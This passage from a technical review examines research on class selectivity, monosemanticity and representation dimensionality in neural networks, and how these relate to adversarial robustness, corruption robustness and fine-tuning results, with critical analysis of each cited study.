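PCA can also overcount dimensions, because it only uses straight directions. If the points lie on a circle, PCA needs two components, but the circle's intrinsic dimension is 1 because the angle alone gives each point's position. To estimate intrinsic dimension, Leavitt and Morcos used a method based on nearest neighbours. For each image, it finds the two other images that produce the most similar activity in the layer, and divides the distance to the second nearest by the distance to the nearest. If the points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, the share of points with a ratio above x is x⁻ᵈ. The ratio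 is therefore above 2 for half the points on a line, a quarter of those on a plane and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The method estimates d from the observed ratios.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that the estimate is too low when the true dimension is high, unless the number of images grows exponentially with the dimension. The estimate may therefore understate the differences between networks, but the pattern across networks was still much the same as with PCA.

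### Selectivity and dimensionality in trained networks

Networks with lower selectivity had higher dimensionality in the first nine layers of ResNet18 and in all layers of ResNet20.

High selectivity doesn't by definition imply low dimensionality. Suppose a layer has five units and the data have five equally common classes, and each unit responds only to its own class, always at the same level. Mean selectivity is 1. Exactly one unit is on for each image, so any four units determine the fifth. PCA therefore finds four components of equal size, and dimensionality is 0.8. If all five units instead respond only to cats and always rise together, mean selectivity is still 1, but dimensionality is 0.2. The low dimensionality of the highly selective networks therefore suggests that many of their units respond to the same images, or that a few units vary far more than the rest.

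Leavitt and Morcos then measured how perturbations change a layer's activity. They ran the clean and altered versions of each image through the network, subtracted one version's activity from the other's, and applied PCA to the differences. They did this for every corruption at every severity, and for a 40-step PGD attack, which by the earlier calculation probably changed each pixel by about one brightness step.

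In early layers, the changes caused by corruptions varied along more directions than the clean activity did, and this difference was larger in low-selectivity networks. Attacks raised early-layer dimensionality much more than corruptions did.

The dimensionality of a change reflects how varied the changes are across images, and depends little on how many units change for any one image. Leavitt and Morcos interpret a high-dimensional change as one that affects more units, which isn't quite right. If a perturbation moves all five units of a layer up or down together, by a different amount for each image, every unit changes but the dimensionality is only 0.2. If it moves just one unit per image, a different one from image to image, up or down at random, the dimensionality is 1.

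Corruptions such as fog or extra brightness alter all images in similar ways, so the resulting changes share a few directions. PGD calculates a separate pattern of pixel changes for each image. That alone could make the changes from an attack higher-dimensional, even if the attack had no special effect on the directions that matter for classification. Random noise of the same size as the attack would be a fairer comparison, since it also differs from image to image.

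### How evenly units react to small changes

The other part of the explanation concerns single units. For a given image, the input-unit gradient is a vector of how fast one unit's activity changes as each pixel changes. Its length measures how easily a small change to the image can change the unit's activity. Leavitt and Morcos calculated this length for every unit and image, then calculated each unit's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of its lengths across images divided by their mean.

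Suppose one unit has gradient lengths of 1, 1, 1 and 5 for four images. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.73, so the coefficient of variation is 0.87. Another unit has lengths of 3, 3, 5 and 5, with a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 1 and a coefficient of 0.25. The second unit is twice as easy to move on average, and its gradient length varies less between images.

In both ResNet18 and ResNet20, units in high-selectivity networks resembled the uneven unit, and units in low-selectivity networks resembled the steady, sensitive one. Sensitivity also varied more between units in the same layer in high-selectivity networks, though this pattern was less consistent in ResNet18's later layers.

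Much of this result could follow directly from selectivity. A ReLU unit has zero gradient for any image that does not activate it. If a unit's gradient length is 1 for a share p of the images and 0 for the others, the coefficient of variation of that length is √((1 − p)/p). That is 0.33 for a unit active on 90% of images and 3 for one active on 10%. Units that respond to few images will therefore have uneven gradients whether or not the unevenness protects the network.

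### The proposed mechanism

Leavitt and Morcos's explanation combines these measurements with several steps that they inferred.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Units in low-selectivity networks react to small changes more evenly from image to image | Measured in ResNet18 and ResNet20 |
| Activity in low-selectivity networks varies along more directions | Measured, but only in the first nine layers of ResNet18 |
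| Perturbations change early layers along more directions in low-selectivity networks, and attacks do so more than corruptions | Measured, without a random-noise control |
| Attacks push activity along the directions that the network uses to tell classes apart, and corruptions often miss them | Inferred |
| Steadier units and more directions give an attacker more to work with | Inferred |
| Spreading class information over many units dilutes random damage | Inferred |

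The dilution idea takes the earlier comparison between random noise and directed changes and applies it to units instead of pixels. If 25 units carry the same class signal and damage to the image gives each an independent random error, summing them makes the signal 25 times larger but the typical error only five times larger, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves fivefold. Real errors are not independent, because every unit receives the same blurred or noisy image, so the true benefit would be smaller.

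An attacker's push on all 25 units also grows 25-fold, so spreading the signal doesn't help against attacks. That explains why distributed networks might gain robustness to random damage but not to attacks. It doesn't explain why they become *easier* to attack, which also requires their outputs to be more sensitive to their input. The earlier Jacobian measurements suggest that the outputs are more sensitive, which would make tiny attacks more effective whatever the dimensionality.

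No experiment held selectivity fixed and changed dimensionality. The compared networks differ in α, so anything that rises or falls steadily with α will appear to predict robustness, including dimensionality, the size of the Jacobian, the unevenness of the gradients and selectivity itself. Leavitt and Morcos ask whether forcing a network to have low-dimensional representations would make it more selective, but they didn't test it.

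### Networks with low-dimensional activity

Leavitt and Morcos cite three earlier studies to support the idea that low-dimensional networks resist attacks. Only one directly manipulated the dimensionality of a layer's activity.

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, added a side branch to the network during training. The branch multiplied a layer's activity by a matrix W, and a penalty grew with the squared difference between the product and the original activity. After each update, they reduced W to a fixed rank, so its output could vary along only a fixed number of directions. The layer's activity could match that output only by varying along equally few directions. A second penalty kept the activity from shrinking to zero, which would have trivially minimized the first penalty. The trained network classified images without the branch.

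On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet18 kept 26.7% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. It kept 31.3% with the penalty on one layer and 37.6% with the penalty on two layers. ResNet50's accuracy rose from 31.0% to 78.5%.

The ResNet50 result probably overstates the network's robustness. When the attack budget rose to 20/255, accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 76.6%. Yet altered images made with an ordinary network reduced the same ResNet50's accuracy to 56.8% at the smaller budget and 20.6% at the larger one. An attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so gradient masking probably accounts for much of the gain. The attack was also weak. It left Sanyal and colleagues' ordinary networks with 27% to 31% accuracy, whereas the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined has 0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

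Their results on random noise bear more directly on the trade-off. When they added strong noise to each pixel with a probability of 0.4, ResNet18's accuracy rose from 57.7% without the penalty to 75.1% with it. If robustness to attacks required low dimensionality and robustness to corruptions required high dimensionality, accuracy on noisy images should have fallen. However, noise is only one kind of corruption, and the penalty acted on late layers, whereas selectivity and dimensionality were linked in ResNet18 only in early layers. Late layers may work differently, since even the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks had activity with an effective rank of only about ten just before the output layer.

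Sanyal and colleagues also put a hard bottleneck of the same rank at the same place in the network. The resulting network was no more robust than the ordinary one, and sometimes less. They think a bottleneck blocks useful gradients early in training, which the side branch avoids. If so, low-dimensional activity does not by itself make a network robust, and how the network comes to have it also matters.

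Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, used a penalty to push units onto the flat parts of their activation functions, where a small change in input has no effect on the output. On MNIST digits, this raised a small convolutional network's accuracy on FGSM adversarial images from 5.62% to 98.45%. The fully connected networks they analysed were typically sensitive to only one direction in the space of input images.

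However, flat functions have almost no gradient, so gradient masking is a risk here too. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Brendel and Bethge claim that the attacks on these networks failed because of numerical limits in the computation, and that stabilising the computation made attacks succeed again. The study is therefore weak evidence that compressed representations protect a network.

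### Low-rank weights

The remaining study, *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Langenberg, Balda and colleagues, 2019), is about weights. A low-rank weight matrix limits the directions along which a layer's weighted sums can vary, although the ReLU that follows can add more directions.

Langenberg and colleagues prove a result for linear classifiers that makes the idea of an attack surface precise. Suppose pictures have two pixels and the second is always zero. For any such picture, classifiers with weights (1, 1) and (1, 0) give the same score. But an attacker who can change each pixel by ε can shift the first classifier's score by 2ε and the second's by only ε. Removing the weight on the unused pixel therefore halves the attacker's influence without changing the scores of unaltered pictures. The proof covers any data confined to a few directions,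 under a condition on how the weights are spread. It removes weights along directions outside the data, whereas the PCA measure counts directions within the data. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a layer with lower measured dimensionality is safer.

In their experiments, adversarial training produced weights that were lower in rank and sparser, with more of them close to zero. Penalties that encouraged both properties made networks more robust, especially convolutional ones, but not as robust as adversarial training did. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) tested the link between low rank and robustness by pushing networks towards low-rank or high-rank weights late in training. It found that low-rank weights were neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness.

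### Changing the variance spectrum directly

A layer's variance spectrum is the list of its PCA variances from largest to smallest. In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) added a regularizer that pushes this spectrum towards a chosen shape. This is close to the missing experiment, but they did not track selectivity.

They took the shape from recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, where the nth largest variance was roughly proportional to 1/n. According to the theory behind this shape, if the variances fall off too slowly, a layer devotes much of its activity to fine detail, and two almost identical images can produce very different responses. If they fall off quickly, the layer is smooth but can represent less.

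The PCA measure depends strongly on the shape of the spectrum. In a layer with 2,000 units, reaching 95% of the variance takes about 1,330 components if the component variances fall exactly as 1/n (a dimensionality of 0.66), 12 if they fall as 1/n² (0.006), and 1,900 if they are all equal (0.95).

Nassar and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units on MNIST. With the regularizer, its spectrum followed 1/n closely. It had a much higher effective dimension than an ordinary network and was significantly more robust to both FGSM and PGD. Their PGD attack took 40 steps of size 0.01, each a hundred times larger than Leavitt and Morcos's. In this network, dimensionality and robustness to attack rose together, the reverse of what Leavitt and Morcos found.

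When Nassar and colleagues raised dimensionality further, by forcing the middle of three hidden layers to have a flat spectrum, the network became more fragile than an ordinary one. Restoring the 1/n spectrum in the last hidden layer did not fix this. So robustness need not rise or fall steadily with dimensionality, and the best spectrum may lie between steep and flat. A penalty on the Jacobian made their networks more robust still without producing a 1/n spectrum, which again suggests that sensitivity is the more direct cause. These results all come from small networks trained on MNIST, with three random seeds each.

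*Parseval Networks* (2017) also found high dimensionality in networks built to resist attacks. Its method constrains each layer's weights to limit how much a perturbation can grow as it passes through. By a local measure of dimensionality, these networks used about 81% and 56% of the available dimensions in two upper layers, compared with 0.4% for networks trained with ordinary weight decay and data augmentation. The paper calls this puzzling, because weight decay and data augmentation also improved robustness while compressing the data into very few dimensions.

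A more recent comparison supports Leavitt and Morcos. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) compared ordinary end-to-end training with an alternative method called GAL. The ordinary networks were less robust, and the smaller variances in their hidden layers fell off more slowly. The authors attribute the lower robustness to this slower decay, but the two training methods could differ in many other ways, so the comparison shows only a correlation.

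### The dimensionality of images and classes

Other work measures dimensionality in the space of input images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that attacks become easier as the number of input dimensions grows, and left open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible. The number of input dimensions can't explain the effect of selectivity, because networks trained on the same dataset with different values of α receive images of the same size.

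Simplifying the images has had mixed effects on robustness. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020) trained ResNet-50 on low-rank versions of its training images, which keep only the strongest patterns in each picture. This improved robustness to attack on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Vijayaraghavan, 2020) used low-rank representations of images to improve certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation up to a given size changes the network's answer. Such a guarantee doesn't depend on how strong the test attacks were, so it is firmer evidence than most of the results above.

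The strongest recent correlation comes from Salvatore and colleagues. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network was confident enough. They measured the samples' dimensionality with the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the PCA variances divided by the sum of their squares. The two five-unit layers in the table at the start of this section have participation ratios of 2.9 and 1.4.

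CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values. The set of images that an ordinary network confidently classified as "cat" had about 3,060 dimensions, compared with about 250 for the most robust networks. Real photographs of a class have about 10. Across 18 networks from the public robustness ranking, accuracy under AutoAttack fell as this dimensionality rose. This may be because a region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small change is enough to move the image into it. In a simplified model with elliptical regions, the squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimensionality rises from very low to the maximum.

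None of the 18 networks was trained to lower this dimensionality, so the causal direction is unclear. Robust networks are also less confident, typically 60% to 70% on images they classify correctly, so a 90% threshold may pick out a smaller and more uniform set of images for them. The measure also differs from Leavitt and Morcos's in that it describes which images a network assigns to a class. A network could use few directions in a hidden layer and still confidently classify a vast range of meaningless images as cats.

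## Do other ways of training for or against selectivity give the same answer?

They do not. Researchers have used several other training methods to push units toward or away from a single class or concept, and have found small gains in both directions. Methods that raise selectivity in the last layers of an image classifier lower accuracy only slightly and sometimes improve it, whereas the index-based regularizer reduced accuracy whenever it raised selectivity. Much of the disagreement comes from how strongly the methods push units and what they reward. Some may not change the selectivity of single units at all.

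Most recent papers call a unit *monosemantic* if it responds to one concept and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated ones. Class selectivity is the special case of monosemanticity in which the concept is a class label. A unit that responds to every picture containing a wheel is monosemantic, but its selectivity index drops as more classes have wheels.

### Training terms that do not mention classes

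*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) studies a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16, trained on 100 classes of images. Topographic training treats a layer's units as points on a map and rewards neighbours for responding alike. A weak topographic term left accuracy at about 61%, but a term ten times stronger lowered it from 61.2% to 59.6%, a drop of about three times the spread between seeds.

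The units' selectivity barely changed. Their average monosemanticity score, which is higher for more selective units, was 0.234 without the extra training term and 0.236 with the strong version of it, and the difference was not significant. The share of units that scored above 0.5 rose from 0.26% to 0.78%, or from one unit to three in a layer of 384. An extra training term can therefore reduce accuracy without changing selectivity much.

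Penalising activity directly has a clearer effect on the units. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that adding an L1 penalty on activity made units more specific, less polysemantic and less redundant. The penalty grows with the absolute size of each unit's activity, so training tends to silence a unit except where its response helps the classification.

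The same researchers also tried dropout, which sets a random share of the units' activities to zero at each training step. They trained VGG-13 on a subset of ImageNet, with eight runs per setting. The units became both more class-specific and more redundant. Both changes would make sense if the network keeps spare copies of what it needs because any unit may be dropped at any step. Dropout is in effect ablation during training, and the redundancy it produces makes ablation after training hard to interpret.

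Dropout also complicates any simple link between selectivity and generalization. It raises selectivity, while batch normalization and AugMix lower it, yet all three usually help networks generalize.

### Filters tied to one class

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted each filter in the top convolutional layer to respond to one part of one kind of object, such as the head of a cat. Their loss compares a filter's feature map with a set of templates. A map of 14 × 14 positions has 196 positive templates, each with its peak at a different position. A positive template has positive values within about a quarter of the map's width from its peak and negative values further out. One more template is negative everywhere. The loss for a filter is

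loss = −MI(X; T)

Here MI is mutual information, X is the set of the filter's feature maps over the training images, and T is the set of templates. The loss is low when each map clearly matches one template. To calculate the gradient, the program first finds the class whose images activate the filter most. The loss is then lower when the filter's map has a single peak for images of that class and no activation for all other images.

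Zhang, Wu and Zhu show that this loss equals a constant plus two measures of uncertainty. The first is uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the filter's class, which corresponds roughly to class selectivity. The second is uncertainty about where the part lies in the image, which the selectivity index doesn't capture because it averages over positions.

Zhang, Wu and Zhu applied the loss to the top convolutional layer and to a new layer above it, in AlexNet and three versions of VGG. The early layers of all the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and the researchers then fine-tuned the networks on pictures of animals. They left out ResNets because skip connections tend to mix the patterns of different filters in one feature map.

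The interpretable networks were less accurate than the ordinary ones in all 12 comparisons on recognising a single kind of animal, by 0.2 to 3.3 points, but more accurate in all eight comparisons on telling several kinds apart, by 0.5 to 8 points. Some of those gains are over weak baselines. In a test with 30 kinds of animal, the networks made a separate yes-or-no decision for each kind, and accuracy was averaged over the decisions. If each picture shows one animal, a network that always outputs "no" scores 29/30, or 96.7%. The ordinary VGG-M scored 96.73%, and its interpretable version 97.99%. The extra layer could also explain part of the gain.

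The researchers measured how often a filter's most active region overlapped with a labelled body part. In VGG-16 networks trained on single categories, this score rose from 0.50 to 0.77. They computed it only on images of the filter's own class, so it doesn't measure whether the filter also responded to other classes.

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, let the network decide which filters serve which classes. They placed a table of gates after the last convolutional layer, with one row per class and one column per filter. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1, and every filter must have a gate of 1 for at least one class. In one epoch out of three, training multiplies the filters' activity by the row for the image's true class. If the row for cats is 1, 0, 0.2 and 1, a picture of a cat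 reaches the output layer through the first and last filters and a trickle from the third. The full loss is

loss = CE(ordinary) + λ₁ × CE(gated) + λ₂ × d(sum of all gates, g)

CE is the cross-entropy with and without the gates, and d is a penalty that applies only when the gates add up to more than a chosen limit g. The penalty keeps most gates near zero. At test time the gates are removed and the network runs as usual.

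Low loss in the gated epochs doesn't prove that the filters are selective, because the gates depend on the true label and the pattern of silenced filters already gives the output layer the answer. Liang and colleagues ran two separate checks. In one, they calculated the mutual information between each ResNet20 filter's activity and each class, and averaged the highest value over the filters. The average was 0.160 with the gates and 0.112 with ordinary training. A perfect detector of one of ten equally common classes would score about 0.325, so the gates raised the average from about a third of that maximum to about half.

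They also found that the gated network could no longer recognise planes once they removed the filters with a gate above 0.5 for planes. An ordinary network still could after losing the 10% of its filters that responded most to planes. Recognising planes depended on a few filters in the gated network but was spread across more of them in the ordinary one.

| Network and data | Classes | Filters in the gated layer | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after gated training |
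|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 64 | 91.69% | 91.92% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1,000 | 512 | 69.76% | 67.84% |
| ResNet152, six animals from PASCAL VOC | 6 | 2,048 | 84.47% | 85.18% |

### Why these methods cost so little accuracy

These methods act only on the last layers, but that can't explain why they do so little damage, because Leavitt and Morcos's regularizer did the most damage in those layers.

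A better explanation is how strongly each method increases selectivity. The gates raised the mutual information score by less than half, while a large positive α drives mean selectivity close to 1. ResNet20 also lost little accuracy when trained mildly for a higher selectivity index (α = 0.1). The gated network's 0.23-point gain on CIFAR-10 amounts to 23 images out of 10,000, about as much as one would expect from a change of seed. Both results may therefore reflect a mild increase in selectivity that barely changes accuracy. A proper comparison would require the gated network's selectivity index.

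The methods also differ in whether they encourage units to cover all the classes. The selectivity index doesn't depend on this coverage. In the gated epochs, a class without filters of its own would usually be misclassified, which would raise the cross-entropy, so the gates push towards selective filters that together cover all the classes. The filter loss of Zhang, Wu and Zhu doesn't require this coverage, but it acts on networks that already have useful features, and they give it a small weight relative to the classification loss.

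The number of filters per class also matters. The gated layer had about six filters per class in the CIFAR-10 network and over 300 in the six-animal network, and neither network lost accuracy. The ImageNet network had about one filter for every two classes, and its accuracy fell by 1.9 points. Its final gates averaged 0.0016, or about 1.6 classes per filter. That gives a total gate weight of roughly 820 for 1,000 classes, so a class had less than one full filter on average. The index-based regularizer met a similar limit in ResNet18's narrow first layer.

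### Suppressing monosemantic neurons

Text has no fixed list of classes, so researchers who want to change the selectivity of language models need a measure that works without labels. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) proposed one in *Learning from Emergence* and used it to suppress monosemantic neurons. They were motivated by an experiment on Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. Switching off a neuron that responded to French text raised the loss on French less in the larger models. They took this as a hint that larger models rely less on monosemantic neurons and perform better partly for that reason. Redundancy could produce the same pattern, because a larger model has more neurons that could also respond to French.

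Their Monosemantic Scale for a neuron with current activity z is

φ = (z − mean)² / variance

where the program keeps a running mean and variance of the neuron's past activity. A high φ means that the neuron is responding far more strongly (or weakly) than usual, which is what a neuron for a rare concept would do. The measure is cheap, but it doesn't distinguish one concept from many. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 10 for 1% of inputs and 0 for the rest. Its mean is 0.1, its variance is 0.99, and φ is 99 whenever it is active. That is true whether the 1% are all in French or are a jumble of unrelated sentences. The average of φ over all inputs is also about 1 for every neuron, by construction, so the scale can flag unusual responses but can't rank neurons by their average score.

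The method finds the neuron with the highest φ and replaces its activity with its mean, so later layers must work without its signal. This alone would not make the neuron less selective. Suppose its activity is 7, its mean is 1, and the network would do better with a value above 1. If the program gets the 1 by subtracting a constant 6 from the activity, then pushing the output up to 2 raises the activity to 8. Wang and colleagues instead subtract the activity from a constant 8. The output is still 1, but pushing it up to 2 lowers the activity to 6. They call this reversed deactivation and switch it off at test time.

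They applied it mostly while fine-tuning networks that others had already trained:

- BERT, a language model, improved from 79.6 to 80.2 on average over GLUE, a set of language tasks. The gain came mainly from two tasks, where scores rose by 2.4 and 1.8 points, and one task got worse by 1.3.
- Swin, a vision transformer, gained 0.2 points on ImageNet in its two smaller sizes and nothing in the largest.
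- A network that forecasts rain from radar images improved its mean squared error by 0.01%.

With extra tuning the results were somewhat better, with a score of 80.5 on GLUE and a gain of 0.1 to 0.3 points on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues' significance tests use these tuned results and give p-values of 0.02 for GLUE, 0.07 for ImageNet and 0.06 for the rain forecasts. The ImageNet test uses only three pairs of numbers, one for each network size. The BERT baseline comes from the original BERT paper, so differences in set-up could account for part of the gain on GLUE.

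It is also doubtful that lower monosemanticity caused the gains. Replacing the activity with its mean, which Wang and colleagues argue does nothing to suppress the neuron, gave nearly the same results in the two smaller Swin networks. They checked the effect directly on the largest Swin network by comparing φ before and after single training updates, and found that it fell by an average of 0.013% with reversed deactivation and 0.003% without. They attribute the small figures to the low learning rate, but the check doesn't show that the finished networks were less monosemantic. Knocking out the most unusual activity at each step resembles a targeted form of dropout, which could improve results for other reasons.

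When Wang and colleagues trained the rain network with the method from the start and then fine-tuned it without the method, its squared error fell by 1.3%. In Ranadive and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, an early penalty harmed ResNet-50. But the method affects only a few activities at a time, so it is a much gentler intervention than their penalty.

### Encouraging them instead

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, dispute both the premise and the advice. To compare models of different sizes, they used a measure based on a neuron's weights, the product of its bias and the length of its input weight vector. In a simplified model where a layer packs n mutually exclusive features evenly around a circle, this product is

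cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1)

The measure is 0.33 for three features, −0.45 for five and −2.4 for eight, so a lower value suggests that neurons share more features. On this measure, Pythia-410M was more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B was less monosemantic than the larger Pythia-1.4B. The two largest GPT-2 models compared were more monosemantic than a medium-sized one. The paper concludes that monosemanticity has no clear relation to model size, which removes much of the reason for suppressing it.

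Yan and colleagues then looked at changes within a single model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one of which people prefer. It raised their measure in the earlier layers of three GPT-2 models and lowered it in later ones. They took this as a sign that monosemanticity accompanies better alignment with human preferences, and added a term to encourage it:

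penalty = ‖zzᵀ − I‖²

Here z is a layer's normalised activity and I is the identity matrix. They describe the quantity they want to raise as one minus the cosine similarity between the activity for different inputs, so the penalty is low when different inputs produce very different activity.

This penalty is a weak stand-in for monosemanticity. Suppose two neurons respond to two inputs with (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one input and the similarity between the inputs is 0. If we rotate the activity by 45 degrees, the responses become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The similarity is still 0, but both neurons now respond to both inputs. The penalty is the same in both cases, so it can't favour the monosemantic one. Reading zzᵀ as a comparison between neurons instead of inputs doesn't help, because a rotation leaves the identity matrix unchanged.

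The mathematical argument for the link also has a gap. For a linear layer with weights W and inputs X, it assumes that WᵀW is a diagonal matrix D and that XᵀX = I, and concludes that the activity Z = WX satisfies ZᵀZ = XᵀDX = D. The last equality does not always hold. If D has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and the two inputs are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the off-diagonal entries of ZᵀZ are 0.5 instead of 0.

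Yan and colleagues separately measured how much activity varied across neurons. With the penalty, it varied more in the deeper layers of two Llama models, which they interpret as sparser activity. Sparse activity often accompanies monosemantic neurons, but it doesn't show that each neuron responds to a single concept.

The penalty improved performance when Yan and colleagues applied it, with a weight of 0.0001, to one block of the network during DPO. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, judged whether each response met a written criterion.

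| Model | Test | DPO | DPO with an L1 penalty | DPO with decorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Toxicity | 44.0% | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Reframing negative thoughts | 45.6% | 47.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | Sycophancy | 11.1% | 13.3% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Toxicity | 56.0% | 58.0% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Reframing negative thoughts | 78.3% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
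| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Sycophancy | 13.3% | 11.1% | 17.8% |

Llama 2's chat version, which the table leaves out, gained 13 points on toxicity and about 6 on each of the other tests. The L1 penalty, which acts on sparsity more directly, helped less than decorrelation in most cases and sometimes made results worse. It did slightly better on toxicity in Llama 3, although the paper states that decorrelation did better in every set-up.

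The tests are small and somewhat unusual. All the sycophancy scores for the two models in the table are multiples of 1/45, so the test may have had as few as 45 prompts. The rise from 11.1% to 22.2% would then be five more acceptable answers. On toxicity, models were scored on whether they continued the given sentence without excessive hedging, so a model that apologised and refused scored badly. The results depended strongly on which block had the penalty.

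Yan and colleagues suggest that decorrelation reduces overfitting by encouraging a model to use more varied features instead of a few that predict the preferred answer. This explanation doesn't depend on neurons being monosemantic. It would also explain why a method meant to raise monosemanticity and one meant to lower it both improved performance, since each may work mainly as an ordinary regularizer. The two studies also don't test the same claim, since Wang and colleagues mostly fine-tuned BERT and Swin on standard tasks, while Yan and colleagues trained Llama models on human preferences.

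### Do monosemantic features resist noise?

In Leavitt and Morcos's experiments, networks with lower selectivity did better on corrupted images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Interpretability* that more monosemantic features are more robust, including to noise in the images. These findings need not conflict, because they concern different parts of a network.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues started with contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture and different features to different pictures. They trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its output features. To get monosemantic features, they used two methods:

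- Non-negative contrastive learning passes the output features through a ReLU during training. The features become sparse, and each dimension responds almost only to images of one class.
- A sparse autoencoder leaves the trained network as it is. It learns to rebuild the network's features from a new layer in which only the few most active units may be non-zero, and the classifier uses the new units.

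The measure of monosemanticity is semantic consistency. Among the images that activate a dimension, it is the share that belong to the most common class. It is close to the precision measure that Leavitt and Morcos used as a check.

| ImageNet-100, share of wrong training labels | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
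| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

With correct labels the three performed about equally, and the advantage of monosemantic features grew with the number of wrong labels. The task is still solvable with 90% wrong labels because the correct label remains the most common one for each class, at 10% against about 0.9% for each wrong label. On CIFAR-100, the gains with 90% wrong labels were smaller, at 3.4 points for the autoencoder and 9.2 for non-negative features. Non-negative features also did 1.7 points worse there with clean labels. The gains also grew as noise in the test images got stronger.

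The earlier rotation argument applies here too. Rotating the non-negative features can mix their dimensions so that none is monosemantic. A linear classifier trained by plain gradient descent, from starting weights that favour no direction, would do just as well on the rotated features, because rotating its weights in the same way gives the same scores. The gain must therefore come from how the images are arranged in the feature space, not from single units responding to single classes. Optimizers that scale each weight separately, such as Adam, break the exact equality, but the rotation would still be a good control.

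So these results don't conflict with the corruption results. Leavitt and Morcos lowered the selectivity of every hidden layer, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues changed the output features and compared classifiers trained on top. The hidden layers in the second study might have been more or less selective than usual. Wrong training labels also differ from blurred or noisy test images because they affect what the classifier learns.

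Zhang, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned whole networks, where the rotation argument doesn't apply. Keeping the features non-negative raised validation accuracy by up to 3.9 points with 10% of the training images and by up to 11.9 points with wrong labels. In the tests with few images, the constraint lowered training accuracy but raised validation accuracy, so it reduced overfitting. In a third set of experiments, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat with MonoLoRA, which adds ReLUs to the small set of weights that fine-tuning adjusts. On a sentiment task, accuracy rose from 92.8% with the standard method to 94.8%, and an automatic score for harmful responses fell from 7.9 to 3.5, below the original model's 4.8. On an instruction-following task, the harm score hardly changed. They measured how sparse the adjusted weights' activity was (37% to 46% zeros) but didn't check whether neurons became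 monosemantic.

Their theoretical explanation is weaker than the experiments. In a toy model, an input has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the label depends on which is larger. The layer has a single unit. A monosemantic unit outputs x₁, and a polysemantic one outputs x₁ − x₂. With correct labels the polysemantic unit is better, as they acknowledge, because its sign gives the answer. They prove that the monosemantic unit is better when at least a quarter of the labels are wrong, judged by

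J = (difference between the class means) / (σ₀σ₁)

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations within the two classes. But J depends on the scale of the unit. Doubling its output doubles the numerator and quadruples the denominator, so J halves, although the classes are no harder to separate. The measure d′ does not have this problem. With 30% wrong labels, d′ is about 0.70 for the polysemantic unit and 0.50 for the monosemantic one, and the polysemantic unit stays ahead at every noise rate below one half. The toy model therefore doesn't explain the gains in real networks.

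Later work has focused on the autoencoder. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gave more weight to the monosemantic dimensions of a non-negative ResNet-18 when training an autoencoder on it. This raised the semantic consistency of the autoencoder's units but left the network unchanged.

The limited evidence on attacks from other methods agrees with Leavitt and Morcos's. Liang and colleagues attacked their gated ResNet20 with two methods that change one or a few pixels and don't use the network's gradients. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 14% and 15% on an ordinary network. These are not the standard attacks, and the result is little evidence of how the network would hold up under AutoAttack.

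The table lists the methods for which the studies compare performance.

| Method | Direction | Where applied | Effect on performance | Separate check of selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topographic term (*Topographic Training*) | None intended for single units | Vision transformer | No change when weak; 1.6 points worse when strong | Yes; no significant change |
| Filter loss (Zhang, Wu and Zhu) | Raise | Top convolutional layer and one added layer | 0.2 to 3.3 points worse on one category; 0.5 to 8 points better on several | Body parts only, within the filter's own class |
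| Class-specific gates (Liang and colleagues) | Raise | Last convolutional layer | 1.9 points worse on ImageNet; 0.2 and 0.7 points better on smaller tasks | Mutual information and filter removal; both show a rise |
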